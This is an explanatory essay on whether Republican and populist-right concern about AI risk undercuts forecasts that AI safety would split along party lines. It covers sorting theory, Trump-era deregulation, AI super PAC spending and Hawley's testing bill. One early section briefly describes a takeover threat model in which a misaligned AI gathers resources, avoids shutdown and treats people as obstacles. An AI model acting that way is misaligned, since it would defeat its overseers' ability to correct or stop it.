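# Republican and populist-right concern about AI as evidence against partisan sorting

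## The prediction that AI risk would divide the parties

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It became a topic in mainstream American politics in 2023, and people who worked on it soon began to worry about which party would become identified with the issue. A common forecast was that Democrats would take up AI safety, while Republicans would favor deregulation and mock people who took the risk seriously as "doomers". Since then, the Trump administration and most Republicans in Congress have favored light regulation. But other Republicans have called for limits on AI, including senators, state officials, religious conservatives and broadcasters of the populist right, which sets ordinary people against elites, including large technology companies. Whether these dissenters prove the forecast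 wrong depends on exactly what it predicted and on how a party becomes identified with an issue.

### What people fear

*The Problem*, an introduction to the subject on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, starts from the claim that AI abilities will not stop at the human level. It then claims that building a system far more capable than people would be lethally dangerous if the system had the wrong goals. The system would not need to be malicious, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computers and energy, and harder to reach once the system is shut down. A system that could outplan its overseers would therefore have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, and people might be an obstacle. People might also cause mass death by using AI themselves, for instance to design a pathogen.

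Critics usually dispute the middle of this argument. They doubt that trained systems will pursue goals so single-mindedly, or they expect companies to notice and fix the problem first. Experts disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has himself given widely different estimates. He has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years at 10 percent, and in April 2024 he said he actually put the existential threat above 50 percent.

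Most voters have little basis for judging AI risk themselves. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that most people find AI only modestly useful, like a smarter Google search, while many who build it worry that it could severely damage or destroy humanity. Voters who know AI mainly as a better search engine have to rely on others to judge its dangers, and in American politics, whom people trust often depends on their party.

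### Sorting and polarization

Partisan sorting happens when people's positions on an issue come to line up with their party. Polarization is the movement of positions toward opposite extremes. Journalists tend to call both polarization, but either can happen without the other. In his 2016 Hoover Institution essay *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, the political scientist Morris Fiorina illustrates this with an imaginary electorate of 300 people.

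| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 liberals, 30 conservatives | 100 moderates | 30 liberals, 70 conservatives |
| Polarization only | 105 liberals, 45 conservatives | none | 45 liberals, 105 conservatives |
| Sorting only | 100 liberals | 100 moderates | 100 conservatives |
| Both | 150 liberals | none | 150 conservatives |

With polarization only, no moderates remain, but 30 percent of each party still disagrees with its majority, the same share as at the start. With sorting only, the country has the same number of liberals, moderates and conservatives as before, but knowing a person's party is now enough to know their ideology.

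The same distinction applies to AI. If half of Republicans came to want a halt to AI development and half wanted no rules at all, and Democrats split the same way, the country would have polarized over AI without sorting. If voters in both parties grew more worried at the same pace, the country would have neither polarized nor sorted. Forecasters in 2023 and 2024 mostly wrote "polarization", but they feared sorting, where a senator's position on AI safety could be predicted from party alone.

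### How an issue comes to belong to a party

On the standard account, the political class sorts first, and the attentive public notices and sorts later. Fiorina counts this among the findings that political scientists can accept with some confidence. John Zaller set out the top-down theory in a 1992 book, where he argued that science-minded experts originate new party positions. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), he withdrew that part of the theory and attributed new positions mainly to interest groups, political intellectuals and perhaps ambitious politicians. If he is right, agreement among AI researchers would not by itself settle where either party stands, and the organized groups inside each coalition would matter more.

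Voters then have to receive an elite cue, which is a signal from a party leader or trusted media figure that tells supporters which position belongs to their side. Few voters will ever read an AI bill. They hear about it from people they already listen to, who need not hold office. Zaller mentions Rush Limbaugh, the conservative radio host, as a possible source of cues. So a populist broadcaster and a Republican president can send the same listener opposite cues about AI.

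Voters who receive a clear cue can change their view to match their party's, or keep their view and change party. Fiorina reports that the evidence so far mostly shows voters changing their views, though Mitchell Killian and Clyde Wilcox found the reverse on abortion. A party can also sort without anyone changing, as older members leave and people with more typical views replace them. Congress sorts mainly this way, because individual members' voting records barely change. AI is too new for most members to have a record on it, so the first positions they take may last.

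The resulting package of views can look arbitrary. Tax rates and abortion, for example, have no obvious connection except that the same politicians talk about both. But Zaller found that among the best-informed quarter of registered voters in a 2008 survey, 73 percent of those who did not support higher taxes on the rich wanted to limit abortion, compared with 16 percent of those who supported them.

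In *The Partisan Sort* (2009), Matthew Levendusky applied this account to the decades since the 1970s, when both parties still had strong liberal and conservative wings. He concluded that as party leaders moved further apart, voters responded mainly by sorting, and only a small minority became more extreme.

Trends over time cannot show that the leaders caused this, since much else changed in those decades. Levendusky tested it with an experiment, reported in *Clearer Cues, More Consistent Voters* (2009). In November 2007 he asked 1,763 Americans who identified with or leaned toward a party about five obscure policy questions, such as whether air traffic controllers should remain federal employees. One group saw only a background paragraph. A second group also saw a chart of members of Congress on which the parties stood close together and overlapped. A third group's chart showed the parties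 far apart and each party united. People in the third group were four to five percent more likely to follow their party than people in the second.

That effect is small, and some of it may come from people holding their existing views more strongly rather than changing sides, because Levendusky counted people as following their party only if they "strongly" favored or opposed a policy. But he made the charts deliberately subtle, and he expected real parties to have more influence because they announce their positions loudly and for years. The experiment is relevant to AI because he chose topics on which people had weak opinions, to resemble a new issue on which voters do not yet know where their leaders stand. AI was such an issue in 2023. His theory also implies that a party whose leaders contradict one another gives its voters a poor cue, so open disagreement among Republicans should slow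 sorting among Republican voters even where the dissenters lose.

According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on Zaller's theory, support for a position rises with political knowledge when leaders agree on it, but when leaders disagree, the best-informed voters on each side diverge. American opinion on the Vietnam War went from the first pattern to the second between 1964 and 1970. Sorting on AI should therefore appear first among Republicans who follow politics closely, and a poll of all Republicans could miss it.

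Partisan sorting could also take a long time. The Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, and delegates to the parties' conventions had begun to diverge on abortion even earlier. According to Fiorina, ordinary Democrats and Republicans began to separate only after 1992, nearly two decades after the ruling. Levendusky notes that in the early 1970s both parties still had many members on each side of the question, so voters had no clear cue to follow. If opinion on AI sorted as slowly, three years without a partisan gap among voters would be very weak evidence that the issue won't divide them later.

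Some opinions are also outside leaders' control. Zaller came to think his book had neglected these, and he gives racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes as examples. Politicians often follow such feelings, sometimes before any poll detects them. John F. Kennedy believed in 1963 that voters would remove him from office if he let South Vietnam fall, though surveys did not show that they cared so strongly. If ordinary conservatives already dislike what AI companies are doing, Republican leaders may adjust their cues to suit them. Zaller also takes seriously Gabriel Lenz's finding that partisans adopt a leader's position but then give it little weight when they vote.

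### Who made the forecast, and why

The worry predates ChatGPT. In early 2020, after Andrew Yang dropped out of the Democratic presidential primary, a LessWrong commenter speculated that a Democratic nominee who cared about AI risk might have pushed Trump, and then his voters, into the opposite position. The bluntest forecast appeared on the same forum after the 2024 elections. Its writer expected the bipartisan consensus on AI to collapse, with Republicans becoming accelerationists (people who want AI built faster and with few restraints) and Democrats moving toward the safety camp.

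Few people predicted outright that AI risk would divide the parties. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a LessWrong post from spring 2023, warned of such a divide more than it predicted one. According to the post, public beliefs about AI risk were still weak and did not yet follow tribal lines, and safety advocates should act before those beliefs hardened. People benefit socially from sharing the beliefs of those around them, the post argued, so arguments for those beliefs come easily to mind and arguments against them feel unpleasant. The post treated climate change as the case to avoid repeating.

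Others predicted a partisan split because of the policies AI safety would require. Around the middle of 2023, LessWrong users debated whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of shutting down advanced AI development, should appear on conservative talk shows. One user argued that no cause can win both parties. AI safety needs the government to act against the wishes of a rich industry, this user said, and the left is the side that supports such action, so an interview with the conservative host Glenn Beck would hurt the cause. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, another LessWrong essay, attributes the partisan split over climate to two features of the proposed solutions, which limits on AI share. The climate solutions threatened particular industries, which paid to have the subject coded as left-wing, and they resembled things the left already wanted, such as regulation and international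 coordination.

The argument from remedies is a good reason to expect opposition from business-minded Republicans. It is weaker for the party as a whole, because it assumes that the right wants less government everywhere. Some participants in the 2023 debate pointed to the hard line on China, which has bipartisan support and involves a lot of government intervention. Someone also cited Ukraine as a bipartisan cause, but another participant replied that Republicans were already drifting away from it.

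Judd Rosenblatt, chief executive of AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum before the November 2024 election that he was extremely concerned about AI safety becoming "negatively polarized". He had just spent a week in Washington with Republican members of Congress and staff, and had found them very worried about extinction risk when someone raised it in terms they could accept. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, supplied much of the early money and staff for AI safety, but he thought most effective altruists could not raise the risk that way because they did not understand how Republicans think.

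Rosenblatt's forecast depended on who won the election. If Kamala Harris won, he saw a decent chance that Republicans would lump AI safety in with "woke" causes and reject them all. If Trump won, his administration might lead on AI safety, "and then Republicans will fall in line". He compared this to Covid vaccines, which he thought would have met less resistance on the right if Trump had been re-elected in 2020 and could have claimed credit for them. His worst case was Republicans accepting "the Ted Cruz narrative" and blocking everything. Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, had attacked federal AI safety standards as a woke plan to control speech.

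Trump won, and his administration led on AI, but toward deregulation. This isn't what Rosenblatt hoped for, but it fits his theory that Republicans fall in line behind the president, since they can do so whichever policy he chooses.

On 15 November 2024, ten days after the election, Cameron Berg, Rosenblatt and others at AE Studio published *Making a conservative case for alignment*. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.) The post reported that more than 98 percent of the effective altruists and alignment researchers the group had surveyed that year did not identify as conservative. The group had also spent months pitching AI risk to Republican lawmakers in case Trump won, which suggests they did not think partisan sorting was inevitable.

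At least one forecaster, Odd anon, thought that if the issue polarized, the right rather than the left would probably be the more pro-safety side. Writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, apparently in autumn 2023, Odd anon accepted that this polarization had not yet clearly happened, but cited two polls. In an Ipsos survey, 70 percent of Trump voters and 60 percent of Biden voters agreed that uncontrollable effects of AI might put the future of humankind at risk. In a Monmouth survey, 31 percent of Republicans and 21 percent of Democrats were "very worried" that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. Odd anon added that Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator, had seemed very concerned at hearings. Odd anon did not see a pro-safety right as good news, however, believing that the left held academia, the media and the big technology companies.

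Those polls were taken before party leaders had said much about AI, when voters' opinions are least predictive according to the theory of elite cues. They do show that Republican voters did not start out hostile to the idea of AI risk. Republican leaders who wanted deregulation would have to win over a somewhat worried base.

Hardly anyone in these discussions wanted a partisan fight, but there is a case for one. While Yang was still a candidate, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned whether it would be so bad for AI safety to become a party cause. A party that adopts an issue brings it supporters and can pass major laws when it holds a majority. Out of power, it can still make progress through agencies and private donors, as the abortion and environmental movements have. An idea that everybody mildly likes is easy to ignore. Most safety advocates would reply that the other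 party wins elections too, and that a safeguard that lasts only until the next inauguration may be of little use against a permanent catastrophe.

### Three versions of the prediction

None of these forecasters specified how divided the parties would have to be for the prediction to count as correct, and hardly any gave a date. One exception was a LessWrong commenter who still saw AI safety as bipartisan in 2026 but expected it to become partisan by 2028. Without a threshold or a date, someone who believes the prediction can dismiss any number of worried Republicans by saying that the split hasn't happened yet or that too few Republicans are worried. The forecasters also tended to combine three claims that are better considered separately.

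The uniform prediction is that virtually all Republican officials would take a deregulatory, anti-"doomer" stance. The remark that no cause can win both parties comes close to this prediction. This version is the easiest to refute, because a handful of Republican senators and governors pressing for binding limits on AI would be enough. They would have to keep doing so at some political risk, such as by sponsoring a bill or voting against their leadership.

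A quotation from Cruz is weaker evidence. In September 2026, within roughly 48 hours of a widely shared warning about AI catastrophe, he called the risk "scary as hell", according to Fortune (2026), while Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, was working on legislation to pause AI development. Fortune called the response bipartisan. Because it came from the man whose narrative Rosenblatt had feared, Cruz's remark counts against the anti-"doomer" half of the uniform prediction. It doesn't count against the deregulatory half, because a senator can fear AI and still vote against regulating it.

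The average prediction is that the two parties would differ clearly on average, with some dissenters in each. This is the most natural reading of the forecast that Republicans would shift toward acceleration and Democrats toward safety. Famous dissenters are little evidence against it, since a party's average position can be far from those of its most quotable members. A systematic count of officials' positions, or a series of good polls, would count against it if the gap between the parties was small compared with the disagreement inside them, or ran in the direction Odd anon expected. Officials and voters need to be measured separately. Given how slowly the public sorted on abortion, the early stage of sorting would look like a wide gap in Congress and none among voters.

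The party-line prediction is that Republicans in power would pursue deregulation whatever their dissenters said. It applies Rosenblatt's expectation that Republicans would fall in line behind Trump, and assumes that the party line is deregulation. Speeches and polls are not evidence for or against this version. It fails if Republican votes defeat a deregulatory measure that the party's leaders want, or if a Republican president and Congress enact binding limits on AI developers. A retreat forced by the dissenters would also be evidence against it, but weaker evidence if the leaders later got the same result another way.

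The uniform prediction can be false even if the average and party-line predictions are true, because many parties contain a loud minority that disagrees with the leadership and loses. Evidence that some Republicans are alarmed about AI therefore tests only the uniform prediction, unless it also shows how many are alarmed or what they have achieved.

The forecasts were also about catastrophic risk, and a Republican may want AI restrained for reasons that have nothing to do with extinction. Axios reported in September 2026 that the AI companies worried about a public that "dislikes AI and despises data centers", the warehouses of computers on which the systems run. A county commissioner who votes against a data center because of the noise has not taken a view on superintelligence. Such votes can still hold back sorting on AI regulation in general, by giving conservatives their own reasons to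 support it. The main grounds on the right are these:

- Catastrophe: advanced AI could kill people on a vast scale or put humanity permanently out of control of its future.
- Concentrated corporate power: a few technology companies would gain even more influence over speech, markets and government.
- Children: chatbots can sexualize minors, encourage self-harm or take the place of parents and friends.
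- Work: AI could take jobs and wages from the people whom populists claim to represent.
- Human dignity: machines that imitate or replace people may degrade what many believers regard as made in the image of God.
- States' rights: preemption, the use of federal law to override or bar state laws on the same subject, would stop states from protecting their own residents.
- Electricity and land: data centers can push up power bills and take over farmland.

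## The Republican case for deregulation and the forces behind it

The best evidence for the prediction comes from Republican leaders. Trump's main executive orders on AI impose many requirements on federal agencies but almost none on AI companies, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has declined to rush safety rules to a vote. The arguments for this approach predate the administration, and some are strong.

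### The arguments against regulation

Republicans most often invoke China. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the government's web page on its AI policy, describes a race for "global dominance" in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. Cruz told Axios, in remarks repeated in Straight Arrow's *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*, that whichever nation wins the race, "the values of that nation will dominate AI". Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had already gone further in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, calling Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

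This argument has some force even for a person who fears catastrophe. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the same dangerous systems may arrive slightly later, built in a country where American safety rules don't apply. Critics reply that winning is worth something only if the winner can control what it has built, but a Republican who doubts the case for catastrophic risk has no reason to accept this. A more modest reply, which doesn't depend on that case, is that the American lead should survive a month of testing, since Trump himself calls it "very substantial" in remarks quoted in *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026).

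Regulation could also slow growth. JD Vance, the vice president, warned at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let AI companies apply for waivers from existing federal regulations, on the theory that rules written before the technology existed get in the way of testing new products. Andreessen made a moral argument in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, calling it "a form of murder" when someone dies whom AI could have saved had caution not delayed it.

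The less dramatic and more persuasive version of the argument comes from two legal scholars who favor a government role. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) accept that a 90-day review before release has a real drawback, since a company that takes part ships later than one that doesn't. They cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that companies recently released six models in three months. The federal center that tests them may not have the staff to keep up. Frazier and Rozenshtein still think review is worth the drawbacks. They argue that large companies may put off using AI if they cannot tell whether it exposes them to attack, and that a government without a settled procedure will panic after the first serious incident and regulate indiscriminately. That is plausible, but it assumes that such an incident is coming, which is part of what the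 two sides disagree about.

The argument about incumbents is more specific to technology. Complying with a safety law costs money whatever a company's size. A firm with thousands of employees can hire lawyers and testers, but a start-up may not be able to. A developer who gives a model away for anyone to modify cannot vouch for what others do with it. Vance told the Paris audience to be suspicious when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules. Andreessen borrowed an economist's phrase, "Baptists and bootleggers", which refers to Prohibition, when religious campaigners made the moral case for banning alcohol and smugglers profited from the ban. This account is appealing because it allows that people who fear catastrophe can be sincere and still end up with a law that suits the biggest companies.

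Lawmakers can reduce this effect by setting a threshold, as the Biden administration did when it applied its reporting rule only to models trained with enormous amounts of computing power, far beyond the reach of most start-ups. Leaders of the incumbent companies also don't all favor regulation. In May 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was among those who lobbied Trump against signing an order on AI testing, according to Kahn's (2026) *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, is one of the biggest donors to the main super PAC network opposing strict regulation. If safety rules simply entrenched the leading companies, more of their leaders should want them.

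In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as Trump's AI and crypto czar, accused Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. When the leaders of several top AI labs called for a slower pace in September 2026, Sacks answered that they could slow themselves down. According to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026), he argued that a lab that truly thinks progress is too fast doesn't need Washington to hold back its competitors. Johnson took up the same point.

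It is a good challenge to a lab that warns of catastrophe while building as fast as it can. But a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a less careful one, so a company that sincerely wants to slow down has reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone. A company that wants a cartel would ask for the same thing, so the request is poor evidence of motive. A self-interested warning can still be true, which is why warnings from scientists with no company to protect matter more here than those from chief executives.

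### From the 2024 platform to the AI accord

Before returning to power, Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and to support AI development based on "Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The platform did not mention catastrophic risks from AI.

Biden signed the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required companies training the largest models to notify the government and share their safety test results. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and three days later signed a replacement aimed at removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

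Vance explained the new policy to foreign governments in Paris that February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". An earlier summit in the same series, in Britain in 2023, had been about safety, and Vance was telling the participants that safety was no longer the United States' focus. His remarks were probably the closest any senior official came in the first months to what the forecasters had feared.

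The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, with three parts covering faster innovation, AI infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The Brennan Center (2025), a liberal law and policy institute, counted more than 90 federal actions in the plan and found much of it close to industry lobbyists' talking points, with AI safety mostly left out. This is a fair account of the plan's emphasis, but the plan did recommend federal testing of advanced models for national security risks and research into how AI systems work internally. In December 2025, Trump signed another order, against state AI laws.

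The official position faced its sharpest test in May 2026. The White House had begun to worry about cyberattacks after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly took the risk seriously and wanted an order signed. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, the draft order mostly directed the government to strengthen its own defenses and invited companies to submit their most capable models for review before release. It explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing.

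Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. The White House called off the signing around three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Sacks, who had by then left his post, had phoned the president that morning. He reportedly passed on fears that a voluntary review would become a license in practice and slow American companies down. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the lead over China. One person's blunter explanation to Frazier and Rozenshtein's sources was that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

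The fear of a hidden license had some basis. Tech Policy Press reports that some administration officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new drugs. Still, the episode shows how little political room there was for regulation, since even a draft that required nothing of companies was unacceptable, at least for a few days.

Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. It was largely the same, except that the review period had fallen from 90 days to 30, a change that Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) passed on from Politico as the industry's "latest victory". The text, printed as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts its requirements on the government:

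- Within 30 days, agencies had to give priority to the cyber defense of military and civilian government systems. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws, which AI companies could join if they wished.
- Within 60 days, agencies had to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
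- In the same period, agencies had to design a voluntary framework. A developer may ask whether its model is covered, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose.
- The attorney general must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

A developer that ignores the framework breaks no rule, because the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The test also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen, or that its makers could not reliably shut down, would fall outside the framework unless it was very good at breaking into computers. The administration finished the framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the official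 who confirmed this would not describe its contents.

By September Trump was dismissing the warnings, blaming them on "negative forces" who raised things that would not happen. The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Boudreaux, 2026, *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens*). Two weeks later he brought the heads of the leading AI companies to the White House to sign an accord he called "morally binding". Under its main terms, each company would set up internal controls, have an independent outside auditor check them, and create a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

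Many safety advocates want outside audits, and the accord states that it may make sense to write the steps into law over time. But it has no penalty for a company that stops complying. Vance presented the accord as a reason to work with the companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". On the same day, Trump signed an order replacing the government's term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

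All of this fits the party-line prediction. It fits the anti-"doomer" half of the uniform prediction less well, because Bessent and others in the administration wanted the May order, and Trump eventually signed most of it.

### Endorsements and the veto

Rosenblatt expected Republicans to fall in line behind Trump, who can put pressure on them through primaries. Most Republican members of Congress hold safe seats, so they are more likely to lose a primary than a general election, and Trump's endorsement counts for a lot in a primary. A member who opposes him on AI may draw a challenger without the industry's allies having to recruit one. This pressure has limits, though. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, said in September 2026 that a warning from Anthropic's chief executive had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Rogers was running in a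 swing state, where he also had to consider voters who don't follow Trump's lead.

The veto is harder to get around. Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override one, so a safety law that Trump opposed would need dozens of Republican votes in the House even if every Democrat supported it. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, has been working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a narrow bill that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them, but Trump could veto that too. Basu thought agreement on federal regulation was almost unimaginable in 2026, and probably until early 2029, whichever party won Congress.

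The veto also makes Republican positions harder to read. A senator can sponsor a strict AI bill for the attention, with little risk that it becomes law, while another can stay silent because the bill would fail anyway. Johnson said he would call the House back to vote on AI regulation "if we had the solution", and warned against rushing into rules Congress did not yet understand. His caution may be sincere, but it also spared his members a vote that would have shown which of them disagreed with the president.

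### Where the money went

The technology industry has given Trump's political operation a lot of money. The Brennan Center reported that MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting him, raised $200 million in eight months, a record for a period with few elections. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates. Brockman and his wife gave MAGA Inc. $25 million in 2025. Such donations may get donors a hearing, but they don't show that Trump changed his mind for money, since he had promised before the election to repeal Biden's order.

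The largest network devoted to AI is Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 and wants a single, light federal framework that would override stricter state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and the Brockmans together gave another $25 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker built on federal election filings. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the network and its affiliates had announced a total of over $140 million, whereas the tracker's later figure for the lead committee is $75.1 million. Some of the difference may be pledges, or money held by an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

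Its chief rival, Public First, supports stronger rules and gets most of its funding from Anthropic. Both networks have a separate arm for each party. Citation Needed's *Networks* recorded their spending earlier in the 2026 campaign, so the first and last rows of this table are comparable with each other, but the middle row is a later count. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| Network | Total | For Republicans | Against Republicans | For Democrats | Against Democrats |
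|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, earlier | 24.7 | 9.3 | 0 | 7.2 | 8.0 |
| Leading the Future, later | 37.6 | 18.8 | 0 | 10.6 | 8.2 |
| Public First, earlier | 20.8 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 15.6 | 0 |

Republicans received nearly two-thirds of what Leading the Future spent in support of candidates. Their share grew during the campaign, as most of the money added between the two counts went to Republicans. The network spent $5.2 million, over a quarter of the Republican total, supporting Darline Graham, who lost a Senate race in South Carolina. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that a late addition to the network, formed to back supporters of data centers, spent its entire $2.51 million on her.

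Public First's lean toward Democrats is weaker evidence of partisan sorting than it looks. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on one Democrat, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million of that to defeat him, its only spending against any candidate. Public First spent the rest, and without that amount, its spending would not have leaned clearly toward Democrats.

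Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that shares a strategist with it. Sledge describes the approach as raising a huge fund, punishing candidates who want unwelcome rules, and rewarding friendly ones in both parties. The threat can work without any spending. Greg Casar, a progressive Democrat in the House, said that consultants tell clients to say nothing about AI so that a super PAC won't spend millions against them: "just don't touch the issue at all". The same advice would suit a Republican, but though Leading the Future spent against Bores, it has never spent against a Republican.

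In Republican primaries, the network tended to back the same candidates as Trump. It pledged $1.5 million for three House candidates in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, two of whom had his endorsement, according to Fox News. When the president and the donors support the same candidate, it is difficult to tell which of them will have more influence on that candidate in office.

This kind of money also doesn't explain partisan sorting well, because the donors want allies in both parties. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future transferred $10 million each to its Democratic and Republican arms in the second quarter of 2026. If the group succeeded, Democrats would move toward deregulation too. The president's influence affects only one party, so it is the more likely cause of a gap between them.

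The donors may have overestimated what their money could achieve. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and the campaign finance experts he interviewed thought the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million across 68 congressional races (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Cryptocurrency groups spent about $170 million in the same elections (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

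## Senators Hawley and Blackburn

Among Republicans in Congress, Josh Hawley of Missouri has one of the longest records of trying to regulate AI. He and a Democrat proposed licensing AI developers in 2023, and he has since sponsored bills on testing, chatbots, electricity and hacking. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee has a more mixed record. She cosponsors Hawley's testing bill, but she named her own AI bill after Trump, and in mid-2025 she negotiated and then abandoned a compromise over a proposal to bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for up to ten years.

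### From licensing to transhumanism

In September 2023 Hawley was the senior Republican on a Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology. According to TechYes' *Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year’s end*, he and Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired it, wanted developers of AI models to register with an independent oversight agency. Congress has never passed such a requirement, but the proposal went well beyond anything the Trump administration has accepted since.

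The two senators held a hearing on AI and journalism in January 2024. Hawley asked what Congress would do to help "normal people" protect their work and data from AI companies (Albright 2024, *Hawley calls on Congress to protect Americans from AI*). Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* lists bills he later proposed to stop companies from training models on copyrighted works, make them disclose layoffs caused by AI, and restrict AI collaboration with China. It also reports that he opposed Cruz's attempts to put the state-law moratorium into spending bills.

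Hawley explained his thinking in September 2025 at the National Conservatism Conference, a gathering of nationalist and populist conservatives. He attacked transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome natural human limits, including death. He argued that it amounts to contempt for ordinary people because it means overcoming everything they have in common, according to *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists' Contempt for Common People* (Adams, 2025). "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist," he said, in extracts his office published as *ICYMI* (2025). He cited a chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years, and UnHerd (2025) reported his warning of "a new kind of caste system" with the owners of AI at the top.

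In this speech, Hawley warned about a ruling class rather than a machine that nobody could control. He asked mostly for rules about children, including technical standards to prevent harmful conversations with minors and perhaps age checks for chatbots. The American Conservative, a nationalist-right magazine, said he had chosen the wrong enemy and called transhumanism "a fringe notion". That is a reasonable complaint about the label, but most of Hawley's case still holds because a trucker who loses his job to a machine has the same grievance whatever its maker believes about immortality.

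WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* noted that Mark Zuckerberg was sitting next to Trump a short distance away that same day. The month before, Hawley had opened an investigation into Zuckerberg's company, Meta, after reports that its chatbots had held "romantic" and "sensual" conversations with children.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill, S. 2938, on 29 September 2025, less than four weeks after the speech. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) contrasted the bill with the White House's warnings against regulation.

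The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* covers any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations, the same threshold Biden's order had used. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution. The bill's duties apply to anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use across state or national borders. Starting the training run is enough to qualify.

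These developers would have to take part in a testing program, which the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up. If the department asked, they would have to hand over the system's code, training data, design details and weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves). A developer that did not comply could not release the system, including by publishing it for anyone to download. The fine for refusing to take part, or for releasing the system anyway, is at least $1 million a day. A year of violations would cost at least $365 million, which would ruin a start-up but which the largest companies could probably afford.

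The department would run classified tests and try to get around each model's safeguards, using experts as skilled as a serious attacker. It would then report the risks to the developer and recommend ways to contain them. The bill provides no money for this work.

The bill has no approval step, although Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, described it as requiring "testing and approval" by the department. A developer could release a model that did badly on every test, provided the developer had taken part and supplied what the department asked for. Reason's concern still has some basis, because the bill doesn't define taking part and sets no deadline for finishing the tests, so a slow or hostile department could hold up a release for months. Opponents of Trump's voluntary review raised a similar concern in May 2026, with less justification.

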